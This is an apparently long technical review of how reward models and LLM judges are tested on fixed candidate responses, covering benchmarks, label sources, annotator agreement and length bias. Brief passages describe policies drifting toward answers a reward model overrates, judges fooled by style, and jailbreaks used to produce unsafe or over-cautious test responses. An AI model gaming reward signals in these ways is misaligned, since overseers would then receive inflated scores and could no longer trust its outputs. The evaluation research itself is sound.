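# Testing reward models as verifiers: scoring fixed responses against human and expert labels

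## What is being tested when a reward model acts as a verifier

A reward model takes a task and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. It is nearly always a language model modified to output this score. Developers use reward models where no formula for quality exists, such as for judging how clearly a response explains opportunity cost. People can read two explanations and say which they prefer, and a model trained on many such choices can predict the next one fairly well. The model that produces the responses is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

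Reward models became well known through their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. During the last step, the language model keeps producing new answers, and the reward model scores each batch.

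Best-of-N sampling is simpler and does not change the policy. The system draws N responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Either way, the scores have to be right. Researchers usually check this by running the reward model on existing responses and comparing its output with labels that people or trusted checks produced beforehand. A reward model in this role is a *verifier*, meaning that it judges responses it did not write. A general chat model prompted to grade answers can take the same test, so *judge* here means any model being tested. The stored responses are the *candidate responses*, which are the same for every judge. The stored verdict on each one is its *gold label*.

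### One question, four answers, two judges

Suppose a test includes the question "A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey?" The test's builders have stored four answers and labelled each one. Two judges score all four without seeing the labels.

| Candidate response | Gold label | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 hours 15 minutes, one line of working | correct | 2.1 | 7.5 |
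| B: 2 hours 55 minutes, no working | wrong | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| C: 3 hours 15 minutes, no working | wrong | −1.3 | 6.0 |
| D: 2 hours 45 minutes, half a page of tidy explanation | wrong | 2.6 | 7.2 |

One way to grade the judges is to pair the correct answer, A, with each of the three wrong ones and count the pairs in which a judge scores A higher. Judge 1 gets two of the three pairs right, because it scores D above A. Judge 2 gets all three. The share of pairs a judge gets right is its *pairwise accuracy*, and a judge that scored at random would average 50%.

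A stricter rule gives credit only if the judge scores the correct answer highest of the four, which lowers the chance level to 25%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for most of its test. Under this rule, Judge 1 gets no credit and Judge 2 gets full credit. Best-of-N with N set to four also picks the highest-scoring answer, so a system relying on Judge 1 would have given the user answer D, which is long and neat but wrong.

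If we turn the scores into pass/fail verdicts with zero as the pass mark, Judge 1 passes A, B and D. Judge 2 ranked the answers perfectly, but it passes all of them, including the one that is an hour off. A pass mark of 7.3 would correct Judge 2's verdicts on this question, but nothing guarantees that it would work on the next one, because of how most reward models learn to score.

### How preferences become scores

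Each training example consists of a prompt, the response a person chose and the one they rejected. To build the reward model, developers typically take a copy of a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number, or score, for a prompt and response together. They then need a rule that relates the two responses' scores to the person's choice.

The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If response *i* has score $r_i$ and response *j* has score $r_j$, the probability that a person prefers *i* is

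$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, which moves towards zero or one as the gap between the scores grows. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the loss $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, averaged over all the pairs.

Judge 1 scores A 1.7 points higher than B, so the formula gives a probability of 0.85 that a person would prefer A, and a loss of 0.17 if the person did. It scores A 0.5 points lower than D, which gives a probability of 0.38 and a loss of 0.97. If both pairs were in the training data with A preferred, the second would have about four times as large an effect on the scores. Training therefore mostly adjusts the scores of pairs that the model still gets wrong.

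The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to all four of Judge 2's scores leaves every probability, loss and ranking unchanged. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) explains that replacing a score $r(x,y)$ for response *y* to prompt *x* with $r(x,y) + c(x)$ changes no comparison within a prompt, no best-of-N choice and no pairwise accuracy. The loss determines only score differences within a prompt, so training does not put a 7.2 on the train question and a 2.1 on another question on a common scale.

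In practice, raw scores do carry some information across prompts, although training doesn't guarantee it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled responses to 378 prompts, kept the 30% that each of six reward models scored highest, and looked up people's helpfulness ratings for them on a scale from 0 to 4. The sets chosen by raw score averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random draw. The researchers then subtracted a baseline from each prompt's scores, which doesn't change the rankings within a prompt but removed useful information about the prompt itself. The kept sets got worse for all six models, including the three trained purely on preference pairs, which lost 0.15 to 0.33 points.

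The same work shows why a test of pairs can't replace a test across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without the target had slightly higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected responses rated 0.118 points lower. Someone who wants to filter a dataset or set one pass mark for all prompts needs to test directly whether scores are comparable across prompts.

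An *outcome reward model* trains on responses individually labeled correct or incorrect, so its output has a fixed scale. It is meant to be the probability that a response is correct, and can be checked as one. A *process reward model* scores each step of a piece of reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-judge*, a chat model is given written instructions and returns a preferred answer or a rating, often with a short explanation. All of these judges can be tested offline, though their outputs need different handling.

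### What the test leaves out

A judge in this test only evaluates answers it is given. Picking 2 hours 15 minutes from four options is a different skill from working it out, and probably an easier one, so a high mark is no evidence that the judge could solve the problems.

The test also doesn't train any model. In RLHF, the scores are used to update the policy, which shifts towards responses that score higher. In an offline test, the four answers about the train are already saved in a file, and they would be the same even if Judge 1 had given answer C a high score.

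Direct checking is a third method, and it uses no learned score. For a mathematics problem with a known result, a short program can extract the final answer and compare it with that result. For code, a program can run the function on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For a formal proof, a proof checker can verify each step. Checks like these often supply the gold labels that the judge is compared against in an offline test.

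"Verifier" has two meanings in this literature. In the older usage, a verifier is a trained model that can be wrong. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) nearly reverses this. It reserves "verifier" for an exact, resource-intensive check (answer matching, hidden tests, a proof checker) and uses "reward model" for the noisy score that comes before it and takes fewer resources. That distinction is sensible, but work on testing reward models mostly follows the older usage, so it helps to check early which meaning a paper uses.

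### Where the practice came from

The older usage goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team released 8,500 grade-school math problems and tried to get more correct answers from language models that often made mistakes partway through a solution. For each training problem, they sampled 100 solutions from a model and labelled each by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on those labels to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. On a new problem, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest estimate. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one.

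Their labels had a known flaw, since they marked a solution correct even if it reached the right number through bad reasoning. They also found that a small verifier could do well on a large generator's output, and suspected that it often relied on fairly coarse cues to tell good solutions from bad.

Reward models spread with RLHF over the next two years, but testing them lagged behind. Developers mostly reported agreement with held-out portions of old preference datasets, where accuracy reached only around 60 to 70% because the human annotators disagreed among themselves. In March 2024, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues released RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Its four new sections (ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning) hold 2,985 items, each a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. Many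 of the pairs have a definite reason for the label, such as a bug in otherwise identical code. A judge gets an item right by scoring the chosen response higher, as in the pairwise marking of the train question.

Lambert and colleagues ran more than 80 models through RewardBench. On some subsets even small reward models reached 100%, while on others the best scored about 75% and many did no better than chance. The highest overall score was 89.0. They acknowledged that they had not yet shown whether a high score on RewardBench correlated with usefulness in RLHF.

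### Why people test this way

Reward models are tested on fixed responses mainly because this costs much less than training a policy. The most convincing test would be to train a policy on the reward model's scores and see whether people like the result, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls that "prohibitively expensive" as a routine method. A training run has to generate responses, score them and update the policy repeatedly, often for thousands of batches. Running a reward model through RewardBench's four new sections takes 5,970 scores and no training.

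The results also reproduce well. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski re-ran seven published reward models on RewardBench or its successor, making twelve comparisons, and all twelve scores were within one point of the published figures. An eighth model scored 4.8 points below its published figure on the newer benchmark. A full training run has many more settings that can differ between laboratories than these tests do.

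Every judge also scores the same items. If Judge 1 and Judge 2 had each trained a policy, the two policies would have diverged and the judges would have scored different text, making it hard to tell which judge was more accurate. With stored answers, a researcher can look up answer D and see that Judge 1 scored it too highly because of its long explanation.

### The assumption underneath

Testing a judge on stored responses is useful only if its behaviour on them helps predict its behaviour on new ones. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the general point that when language models are evaluated on fixed candidate responses, the measurements may not match the risk in use if the model produces a different distribution of responses.

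Some uses rely on this assumption more than others. Best-of-N relies on it little when N is small and the samples come from the same policy that produced the stored responses. A larger N relies on it more, because a larger sample is more likely to include a bad response that scores well. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that their results improved as the number of sampled solutions rose to 400, then got worse, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. RLHF relies on the assumption most, because the policy changes in response to the scores and may move towards answers that the reward model overrates.

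A reward model can remain reliable while a policy is being trained. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged 25,600 answers from a small policy during training and marked them against an answer key. A randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one about 96% of the time, and the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. The results were less reassuring in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which tested judges on creative writing. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size tested. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered straight away trained policies with a higher peak rating. The two kinds of judge had different training recipes, and the ratings came from a larger learned model instead of people, so the experiment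 doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference. It does show that the ranking of two judges on fixed responses can reverse when policies are trained on their verdicts.

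## Choosing the prompts and candidate responses

The builder of an offline test must choose the prompts, the models that write the responses, the method for obtaining wrong responses, and the number of responses per prompt. Carelessness in any of these choices can let a judge score well without assessing quality. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) is a good running example because it documents its choices in detail and compares some of them with alternatives.

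### Finding prompts

The easiest source of prompts and responses is an existing benchmark. For the original RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues took chat prompts from AlpacaEval and MT Bench, two popular tests of chat models that already came with model responses. But developers also use AlpacaEval to measure finished policies. If the tests of the reward model and the policy share prompts, a correlation between their results is weaker evidence that one predicts the other.

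Malik and colleagues used mostly new prompts. They kept 1,865 of about 3,000 good candidates, and about 70% of the final set are unreleased queries from WildChat, a project that collects real chatbot conversations with users' consent. For the Safety domain they adapted an existing dataset, CoCoNot, and they wrote the prompts for the small Ties domain themselves. They compared the whole set with twenty common policy benchmarks and found no overlap.

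Real users' queries cluster around common requests. To cover a wider range, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) first listed 49 scenarios: 37 in which a user wants help, such as translation or emotional support, and 12 in which the request is harmful. It then sorted 3,197 prompts from real users into these scenarios. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the reward model that led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024, ranked 14th of 19 judges on RMB. The wider coverage may explain some of that drop, but RMB also differs in taking its labels from GPT-4's scores.

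### When the judge has met the prompts before

A reward model's training data may accidentally include prompts later used to test it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024) had trained their models on 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets when RewardBench's maintainers told them that about 5,000 of the prompts seemed to overlap with the test. A language model had written those prompts, and the maintainers suspected that it had been trained on RewardBench's source material. A script that looks for long shared runs of words found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts in the Skywork data and for 800 in Preference 700K, another popular training set.

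When Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed the overlapping pairs from the dataset at fault and retrained, the smaller model's score rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1, and the larger model's from 93.8 to 94.3. They suspected that many of the removed pairs had taught preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's labels. That's plausible, since a training set can contain a test's prompt with quite different responses. Shared prompts are a reason to retrain and compare scores, because you can't tell from their number alone whether the overlap raised or lowered the score.

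A developer can also fit a benchmark without training on it, by checking the leaderboard after each change and keeping whatever raises the score. Malik and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they compared judges' scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench. The two sets of scores agreed less closely for outside models than for models the team had trained itself. This could happen if outside developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark, because some of the gains would not carry over to the new one.

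The wide range of quality among the team's own models could also explain why their scores on the two tests agree more closely than those of outside models. The range is wide partly because the team trained some of them on deliberately reversed labels, and a wider range strengthens a correlation by itself. Malik and colleagues give both scores for 17 of their models, and the correlation is 0.97, falling to about 0.90 without the three weakest. The looser agreement among outside models is therefore consistent with tuning to the older test but doesn't establish it.

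New prompts help only until developers can download and train on them. *RMB* used the public part of WildChat, which anyone could have trained on. Benchmark builders who have to reuse public data can take an easy precaution described in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) and draw items from the validation portions of datasets, which developers usually leave out of training. Keeping some of the prompts private is safer, but outsiders can't inspect them.

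### Which models write the responses

Twenty models and some people wrote responses for RewardBench 2, and the pool differs by domain. Five strong models wrote the instruction-following responses because the task is hard. The Safety pool has twelve models, including some tiny ones and one known for its lack of safeguards.

Using responses from several model families matters because reward models tend to prefer text from their own family. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight models and had reward models built on three families (Llama, Qwen and Tulu) rank them. Each group ranked its own family's responses somewhat higher than the other groups did, regardless of the preference data used to train the reward models. A test whose correct answers all came from Llama would therefore give Llama-based reward models a small advantage.

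Mixing models creates another problem if the right answers come from one source and the wrong answers from another, because a reward model could then score well by recognizing the source without checking the answer. In the easiest chat subset of the original RewardBench, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. One reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3, got 99.4% on the chat section but only 65.1% on the harder chat section, where the differences are subtler. The mathematics pairs have the same problem, since the correct solutions are human-written references and the incorrect ones are model output.

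Taking all the responses to a prompt from one model prevents differences between models from serving as a cue. Malik and colleagues did this for instruction following, where a response must answer the question well and obey an added rule. If a strong model broke the rule and a weak one followed it, it would be unclear which response should score higher. For Factuality, they tried sets of responses from one model and from several, found no clear difference in difficulty, and used the mixed sets.

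How well a judge catches errors also depends on the strength of the model that generated the responses. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested judges on solutions from generators of different ability. Weak generators made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which judges found easier to reject. Strong generators tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, and judges often accepted these solutions. A judge's accuracy on a weak model's wrong solutions will therefore overstate how well it catches a strong model's.

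This gets worse as a benchmark ages. The newest models in RewardBench 2's pool date from late 2024, and a policy trained today will make fewer and probably subtler mistakes than they did. Scores on a fixed set also rise over time. On RMB's best-of-N lists, an 8-billion-parameter reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) scored 86.4, against 58.7 for its predecessor of the same size. Some of that gain is surely real improvement. But human annotators agreed with RMB's GPT-4 labels on only about three-quarters of a sample of pairs, so a reward model that scores this high may partly be matching GPT-4's preferences.

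Updating an old benchmark means running its prompts through current models and labeling the new responses, which repeats much of the work of building it. Failures can also be hard to find. When Malik and colleagues built the Safety domain, most recent models already declined the requests they should decline, so the team had to use less safe models and simple jailbreaks (instructions that get a model to drop its safeguards).

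### Where the wrong responses come from

RewardBench 2 pairs one correct response with three wrong ones for each prompt, except in the Ties domain, where questions have several right answers. The method for obtaining the wrong responses varies by domain.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Models' ordinary mistakes, plus output from models told to make subtle factual errors |
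| Precise instruction following | 160 | Responses that break an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | Models' ordinary mistakes |
| Safety | 450 | Responses that comply with a request they should decline |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Incorrect answers that the team wrote with help from AI models |

Mistakes that models make naturally are the most realistic, but relying on them limits which prompts can be used. For Math, the team sampled five answers from each of eight models and kept a problem only if it had at least one right answer and three wrong ones. This excludes problems that every model solves and problems that none solves, so the remaining problems are of medium difficulty for those eight models.

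For instruction following, a short program can confirm that a response breaks a rule, but obeying the rule may make the writing worse. One candidate rule required each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and a judge could reasonably prefer a fluent response that ignored it. The team therefore dropped the most stringent rules.

In the newer Safety set, the correct response always declines the request, at least in part, so a judge that scored refusals highest would do very well. The original RewardBench guards against this with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, for which the helpful answer is correct. Anyone using the newer Safety score should also look at a test of that kind.

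To produce the wrong responses for Focus, a language model rewrites the user's prompt slightly, and other models answer the rewritten version. One user asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong responses discuss its effect on post-war diplomacy, its environmental damage and American public opinion. They may be good essays, and the judge only has to notice that they answer a different question. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) builds a judge on much the same idea. The judge infers the prompt from the response, and the paper's examples from RewardBench 2 include off-topic answers that it caught. A high Focus score is good evidence that a judge notices a change of topic, but little evidence of whether it can rank two essays that both answer the question.

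Training data can affect this skill a great deal. When Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model on the Skywork preference data instead of their own Tulu mix, the best Focus score rose from 71.3 to 93.7, while Factuality fell from 74.3 to 62.9. The Skywork data includes about 8,500 pairs in which strong models wrote polished responses containing specific errors. Training on these errors may have helped with Focus, though the comparison can't isolate that cause. Some labels may also be wrong, because the team checked that the rewriting method worked but didn't check every response it produced.

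### Natural and manufactured mistakes

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort tests of hallucination detection by whether the errors arose naturally, came from models under deliberately arranged conditions, or were synthetic. They argue that this choice determines which signals a detector can use, and so limits how well its score generalizes to other settings. The source of the errors in candidate responses limits reward model scores in the same way.

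Malik and colleagues built versions of the Factuality domain with only natural errors, with only errors that models were instructed to make, and with both. The natural version was the hardest, which suggests that reward models are good at spotting induced errors. Those errors may be easy to spot. One wrong response in the published examples mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" in Test cricket, which is unlikely to mislead someone asking about cricket.

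The team still used both kinds because natural errors alone gave too few items. They report combining 213 natural and 269 instructed sets, a total of 482, which is seven more than the domain's final count. Separate results for the two kinds would make the Factuality score more informative.

*OptArgus* (2026), which tests systems that detect errors in mathematical optimisation models, shows how much work a natural set requires. In addition to its benchmark of injected errors, it has thirteen models attempt the same 484 problems, and experts annotate all 6,292 results. Injected errors are useful for diagnosis because their locations are known. The natural set measures how often a detector catches the errors that models really make.

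Errors in generating candidate responses can also go unnoticed. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had language models write correct and wrong answers about Turkish texts. A limit of five tokens (fragments of words), which suited the judges' "A" or "B" replies, accidentally applied to one of the writing models too and cut its wrong answers to a few words. One judge then picked the correct answer 64% of the time in Turkish, against 96% in English. The gap remained after an increase from 50 to 500 items and a controlled change of writing model. Ballı had worked out an explanation for it, but the gap disappeared when Ballı corrected the limit.

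Reading the raw answers revealed the fault, which none of the statistical checks had caught. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 answers from each method of generating responses before computing anything. This would take perhaps an hour and is well worth the time.

Mechanical edits are easier to check. Ballı tried to change a number in each of 50 correct sentences, deliberately let 20 of the changes fail, and found all 20 with a simple comparison of the text before and after. But such edits cover only a narrow range of errors, so a judge that detects a changed number may still miss a bad argument.

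### Length and style

Reward models often give higher scores to longer and better-formatted text, so a benchmark whose correct answers are longer will overstate their accuracy. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this bias with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. A longer version of the false sentence got 4.66.

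The benchmark separates substance from style. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, both right and wrong. For chat, the team used a jailbreak to insert factual errors into correct answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had one correct and one incorrect solution. For safety, they gave GPT-4o over-cautious instructions so that it would refuse harmless requests, and used an uncensored Llama model to answer harmful ones.

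GPT-4o then rewrote each response in three versions, one short, one detailed in plain text, and one detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in three of them (easy), the styles match in three (normal), and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in three (hard). A judge that chose only by how elaborate the style was would get 100% on the easy pairs, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as guessing, so the separate scores are needed to show its bias toward style.

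In 2024, the judge with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs. On hard mathematics pairs it scored 28.4%. Several judges with lower averages did better on hard pairs, including Nemotron-340B at 56.1%, although people often quote the 46.6% as the best hard score. One chat model, SOLAR-10.7B, scored higher on hard pairs (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%), apparently because it favoured shorter or plainer responses, which is also a style bias.

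Those 2024 results no longer reflect what strong judges can do, although style can still mislead a judge. THU-KEG's *RM-Bench* page, which the benchmark's makers maintain, later listed DeepSeek-R1 at 85.3% overall and 80.2% on the hard pairs. The model scored 93.6% on mathematics, where it can probably solve many of the problems itself because it reasons at length before it answers.

Even the normal pairs differ somewhat in length. In the chat domain, the detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351. A builder should report these averages and how well a crude rule like "pick the longest" would score.

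Correcting a reward model's scores for length is another way to see how much length matters. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) did this for 33 reward models, and their accuracy on the original RewardBench rose by 3.11 points on average, so the effect of length on their scores had been lowering their accuracy there. The same correction could have lowered accuracy on a benchmark where the longer response was usually right.

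Rewording the stored text is a further check. *reWordBench* (2025) showed that the scores of leading reward models depend partly on exact wording. When benchmark inputs were altered in ways that should not change the ranking, the models' accuracy dropped substantially, in some cases well below chance.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, designed their test so that a judge can't score well by relying only on cues in the responses. They first had models write four responses to a prompt in different styles. Then they wrote four new prompts, each of which made a different response the best fit. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer suits a request for a legal definition, and a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each response is right for only one of the four prompts, so a judge that ignored the prompt would score 25%. This design tests whether a judge follows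 the user's wishes about style, so testing for factual errors requires other items.

### How many responses to include

Pairs take the least work to build, but longer lists are harder for a model to judge correctly. On RMB's helpfulness prompts, GPT-4o got 81.5% of pairs right but put the winner first in only 63.9% of lists, which contain at least two losing responses. The best results on RMGAP were 70.0% for pairs and 49.3% for sets of four.

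If a judge's three comparisons in a set of four were independent, 70% accuracy on pairs would give $0.7^3$, or about 34%, on sets. The actual figure is much higher because a judge that underrates the correct response tends to get several comparisons wrong at once. Extra wrong responses are most useful when they contain different mistakes, since three near-copies of one mistake add little more than a single copy.

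Each added wrong response also makes suitable prompts harder to find. Models fairly often fail on prompts that yield one right and three wrong natural responses, while a strong policy in use might produce three right answers and one wrong one. RewardBench 2's format suits testing whether a judge can find the one good answer among bad ones. To measure how often a judge would wrongly reject good work, a builder needs prompts with several correct responses, in roughly the proportions the policy produces.

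## Establishing the ground-truth labels

Once the candidate responses are fixed, someone has to judge which ones are good. Nobody can observe a response's true quality directly. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), this is a main reason ranking accuracy became the primary metric for reward models, since it needs only preference labels, which human annotators can supply. The meaning of a ranking accuracy score therefore depends on how those labels were made.

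### Votes from a crowd

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick and colleagues released in October 2024, has a human-preference part with labels from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models, and vote for one or for a tie. The team sampled 50,000 of these comparisons so that 20 popular models appeared equally often. They then removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and kept 16,038 pairs. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the prompts cover more than 121 languages.

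The voters wrote the prompts, so they know what they wanted. But each pair has only one vote, so we can't tell from these data how often a second person would have agreed. Frick and colleagues argue that the size of the set mitigates the noise in individual votes. A larger set does make the average score more precise, but noisy votes also lower the score that a perfect judge can reach, and adding more pairs with one vote each doesn't fix that.

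PPE leaves ties out of its accuracy figure. In 2024, the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the remaining votes, and the best judge of any kind, an ensemble of prompted chat models, agreed with 68.6%. The votes alone can't show whether the disagreement came from mediocre judges or inconsistent voters.

### Answers that a program can check

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that crowd votes are unreliable on hard questions. A hurried voter can tell whether a response is on topic and pleasant to read, but checking a long proof or a program takes expertise. Voters without it may choose the response that is longer or sounds more plausible. Tan and colleagues want a judge to compare responses first on instruction following, then on correctness, and on style only if they tie on both.

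JudgeBench labels answers by whether they are correct. It took questions with known answers from existing tests, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept the questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair contains one right and one wrong GPT-4o answer to the same question. There are 350 pairs: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

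Automatic checks make mistakes too. The team found correct solutions that a checking program had rejected over small formatting differences. A judge could have scored well on these by spotting the odd formatting. The team also had GPT-4o-mini mark every response, and dropped those on which it and the program disagreed. Deciding whether an answer matches a reference is hard enough to have its own benchmark, VerifyBench.

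JudgeBench was difficult for models at the time. Chat models judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a more elaborate one, while the best reward model scored 64.3%. A later revision of the paper adds o3-mini, which scored 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting and got every coding pair right. o3-mini came out in January 2025, so today's strong judges can probably do better.

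Tan and colleagues selected questions in a way that makes the test unusually hard for the model that wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs but only 44.8% on 270 pairs built in the same way from Claude's own answers. A fair comparison between judges should leave out the model that generated the responses, or at least flag it.

Tan and colleagues also had the models solve the questions directly. Overall, GPT-4o did about as well at solving (54.6%) as at judging (56.6%). It was much better at judging mathematics than at solving it (75.0% against 58.9%), but much worse at judging code than at writing it (59.5% against 73.8%), so recognizing a right answer isn't always easier than producing one.

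PPE's correctness part applies the same idea on a larger scale. Four models answered up to 500 prompts from each of five benchmarks, 32 times per prompt, and each benchmark's own checker marked the responses. The final set has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 labelled responses. Judges then compared pairs containing one right and one wrong response. The best average in 2024 was 69%, again from Athene-RM-70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right response in 86% of mathematics pairs but only 54% of coding pairs, a contrast similar to GPT-4o's on JudgeBench.

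Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's responses were correct, partly because a model can guess the right letter on a multiple-choice question after nonsensical reasoning.

### Marking the first wrong step

On hard problems, models often reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models to mathematics problems from four public test sets. About half of the solutions reached the right final answer. Among those, the experts found errors in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of the solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Checking only the final answer would have approved many flawed solutions in this sample, though newer models may well reason more carefully.

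ProcessBench labels each solution with the position of its first wrong step, or marks every step as correct. Annotators stop at the first error because later steps become hard to classify. If a solution wrongly finds that *x* is 2, the next line may follow from that value and still be false.

All the annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed a qualifying examination. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts marked each solution. If they didn't all agree, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same mark. The team discarded the solutions that never got three matching marks, about 30% of the total.

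| Problem set | Solutions kept | Right answers with a wrong step | First three experts agreed (flawed solutions) | First three experts agreed (sound solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 400 | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 1,000 | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts agreed less often on flawed solutions, partly because they had to name the same faulty step to count as agreeing. Two experts can both see that a solution is wrong but place the error at different steps.

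Judges do the same task as the experts. A judge's score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A judge that is right on 50% of flawed solutions and 90% of sound ones scores 64%, and one that always answers "no errors" scores zero. The process reward models available in 2024 did worse than chat models prompted to critique each step, and OpenAI's o1-mini did better than GPT-4o.

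Researchers were still using ProcessBench in September 2026. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new training method beat a matched supervised model by 9.2%, but the best overall result came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale training on step labels. A model trained on pseudo-labels for the steps had a very low F1. There seems to be no easy substitute for careful annotation of step labels.

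### How much do annotators agree?

The share of items on which two annotators agree can look high when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each mark the same 100 responses as pass or fail.

| | Annotator 2: pass | Annotator 2: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1: pass** | 70 | 10 |
| **Annotator 1: fail** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 responses. But each of them passes 80% of the time, so if both had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

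$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the four cells had held 40, 10, 10 and 40, the annotators would still have agreed on 80%, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. A benchmark that reports only "80% agreement" could be in either position.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and ordered ratings such as 1 to 5. For all three statistics, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

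Agreement on preferences tends to be low. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that experts comparing chatbot conversations in the MT-Bench data agreed 66% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.49. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.28 for preferences between text responses in the MultiPref dataset. Alpha was 0.12 for a set of image preferences, 0.04 for video and 0.01 for synthetic speech. For comparison, people labelling small photographs of things such as cats and trucks reached an alpha of 0.88.

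Low agreement means that the labels may contain little that a judge could learn to predict. High agreement shows that the annotators were consistent, but they can all make the same mistake. If three people skim the answers to the train question and are impressed by the half page of tidy explanation in answer D, they will agree on a wrong label. Shared materials can have the same effect. The ProcessBench experts all saw the same reference solution, which surely helped them, but an error in it could have misled them all.

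### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a fraction *e* of the labels in a pass/fail test is wrong, and that the judge is no more or less likely to err on those items than on others. If the judge's true accuracy is *a*, it can match a stored label in two ways. Both can be right, which happens with probability $a(1-e)$, or both can be wrong, with probability $(1-a)e$. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong ones must be the same. The measured accuracy is therefore

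$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

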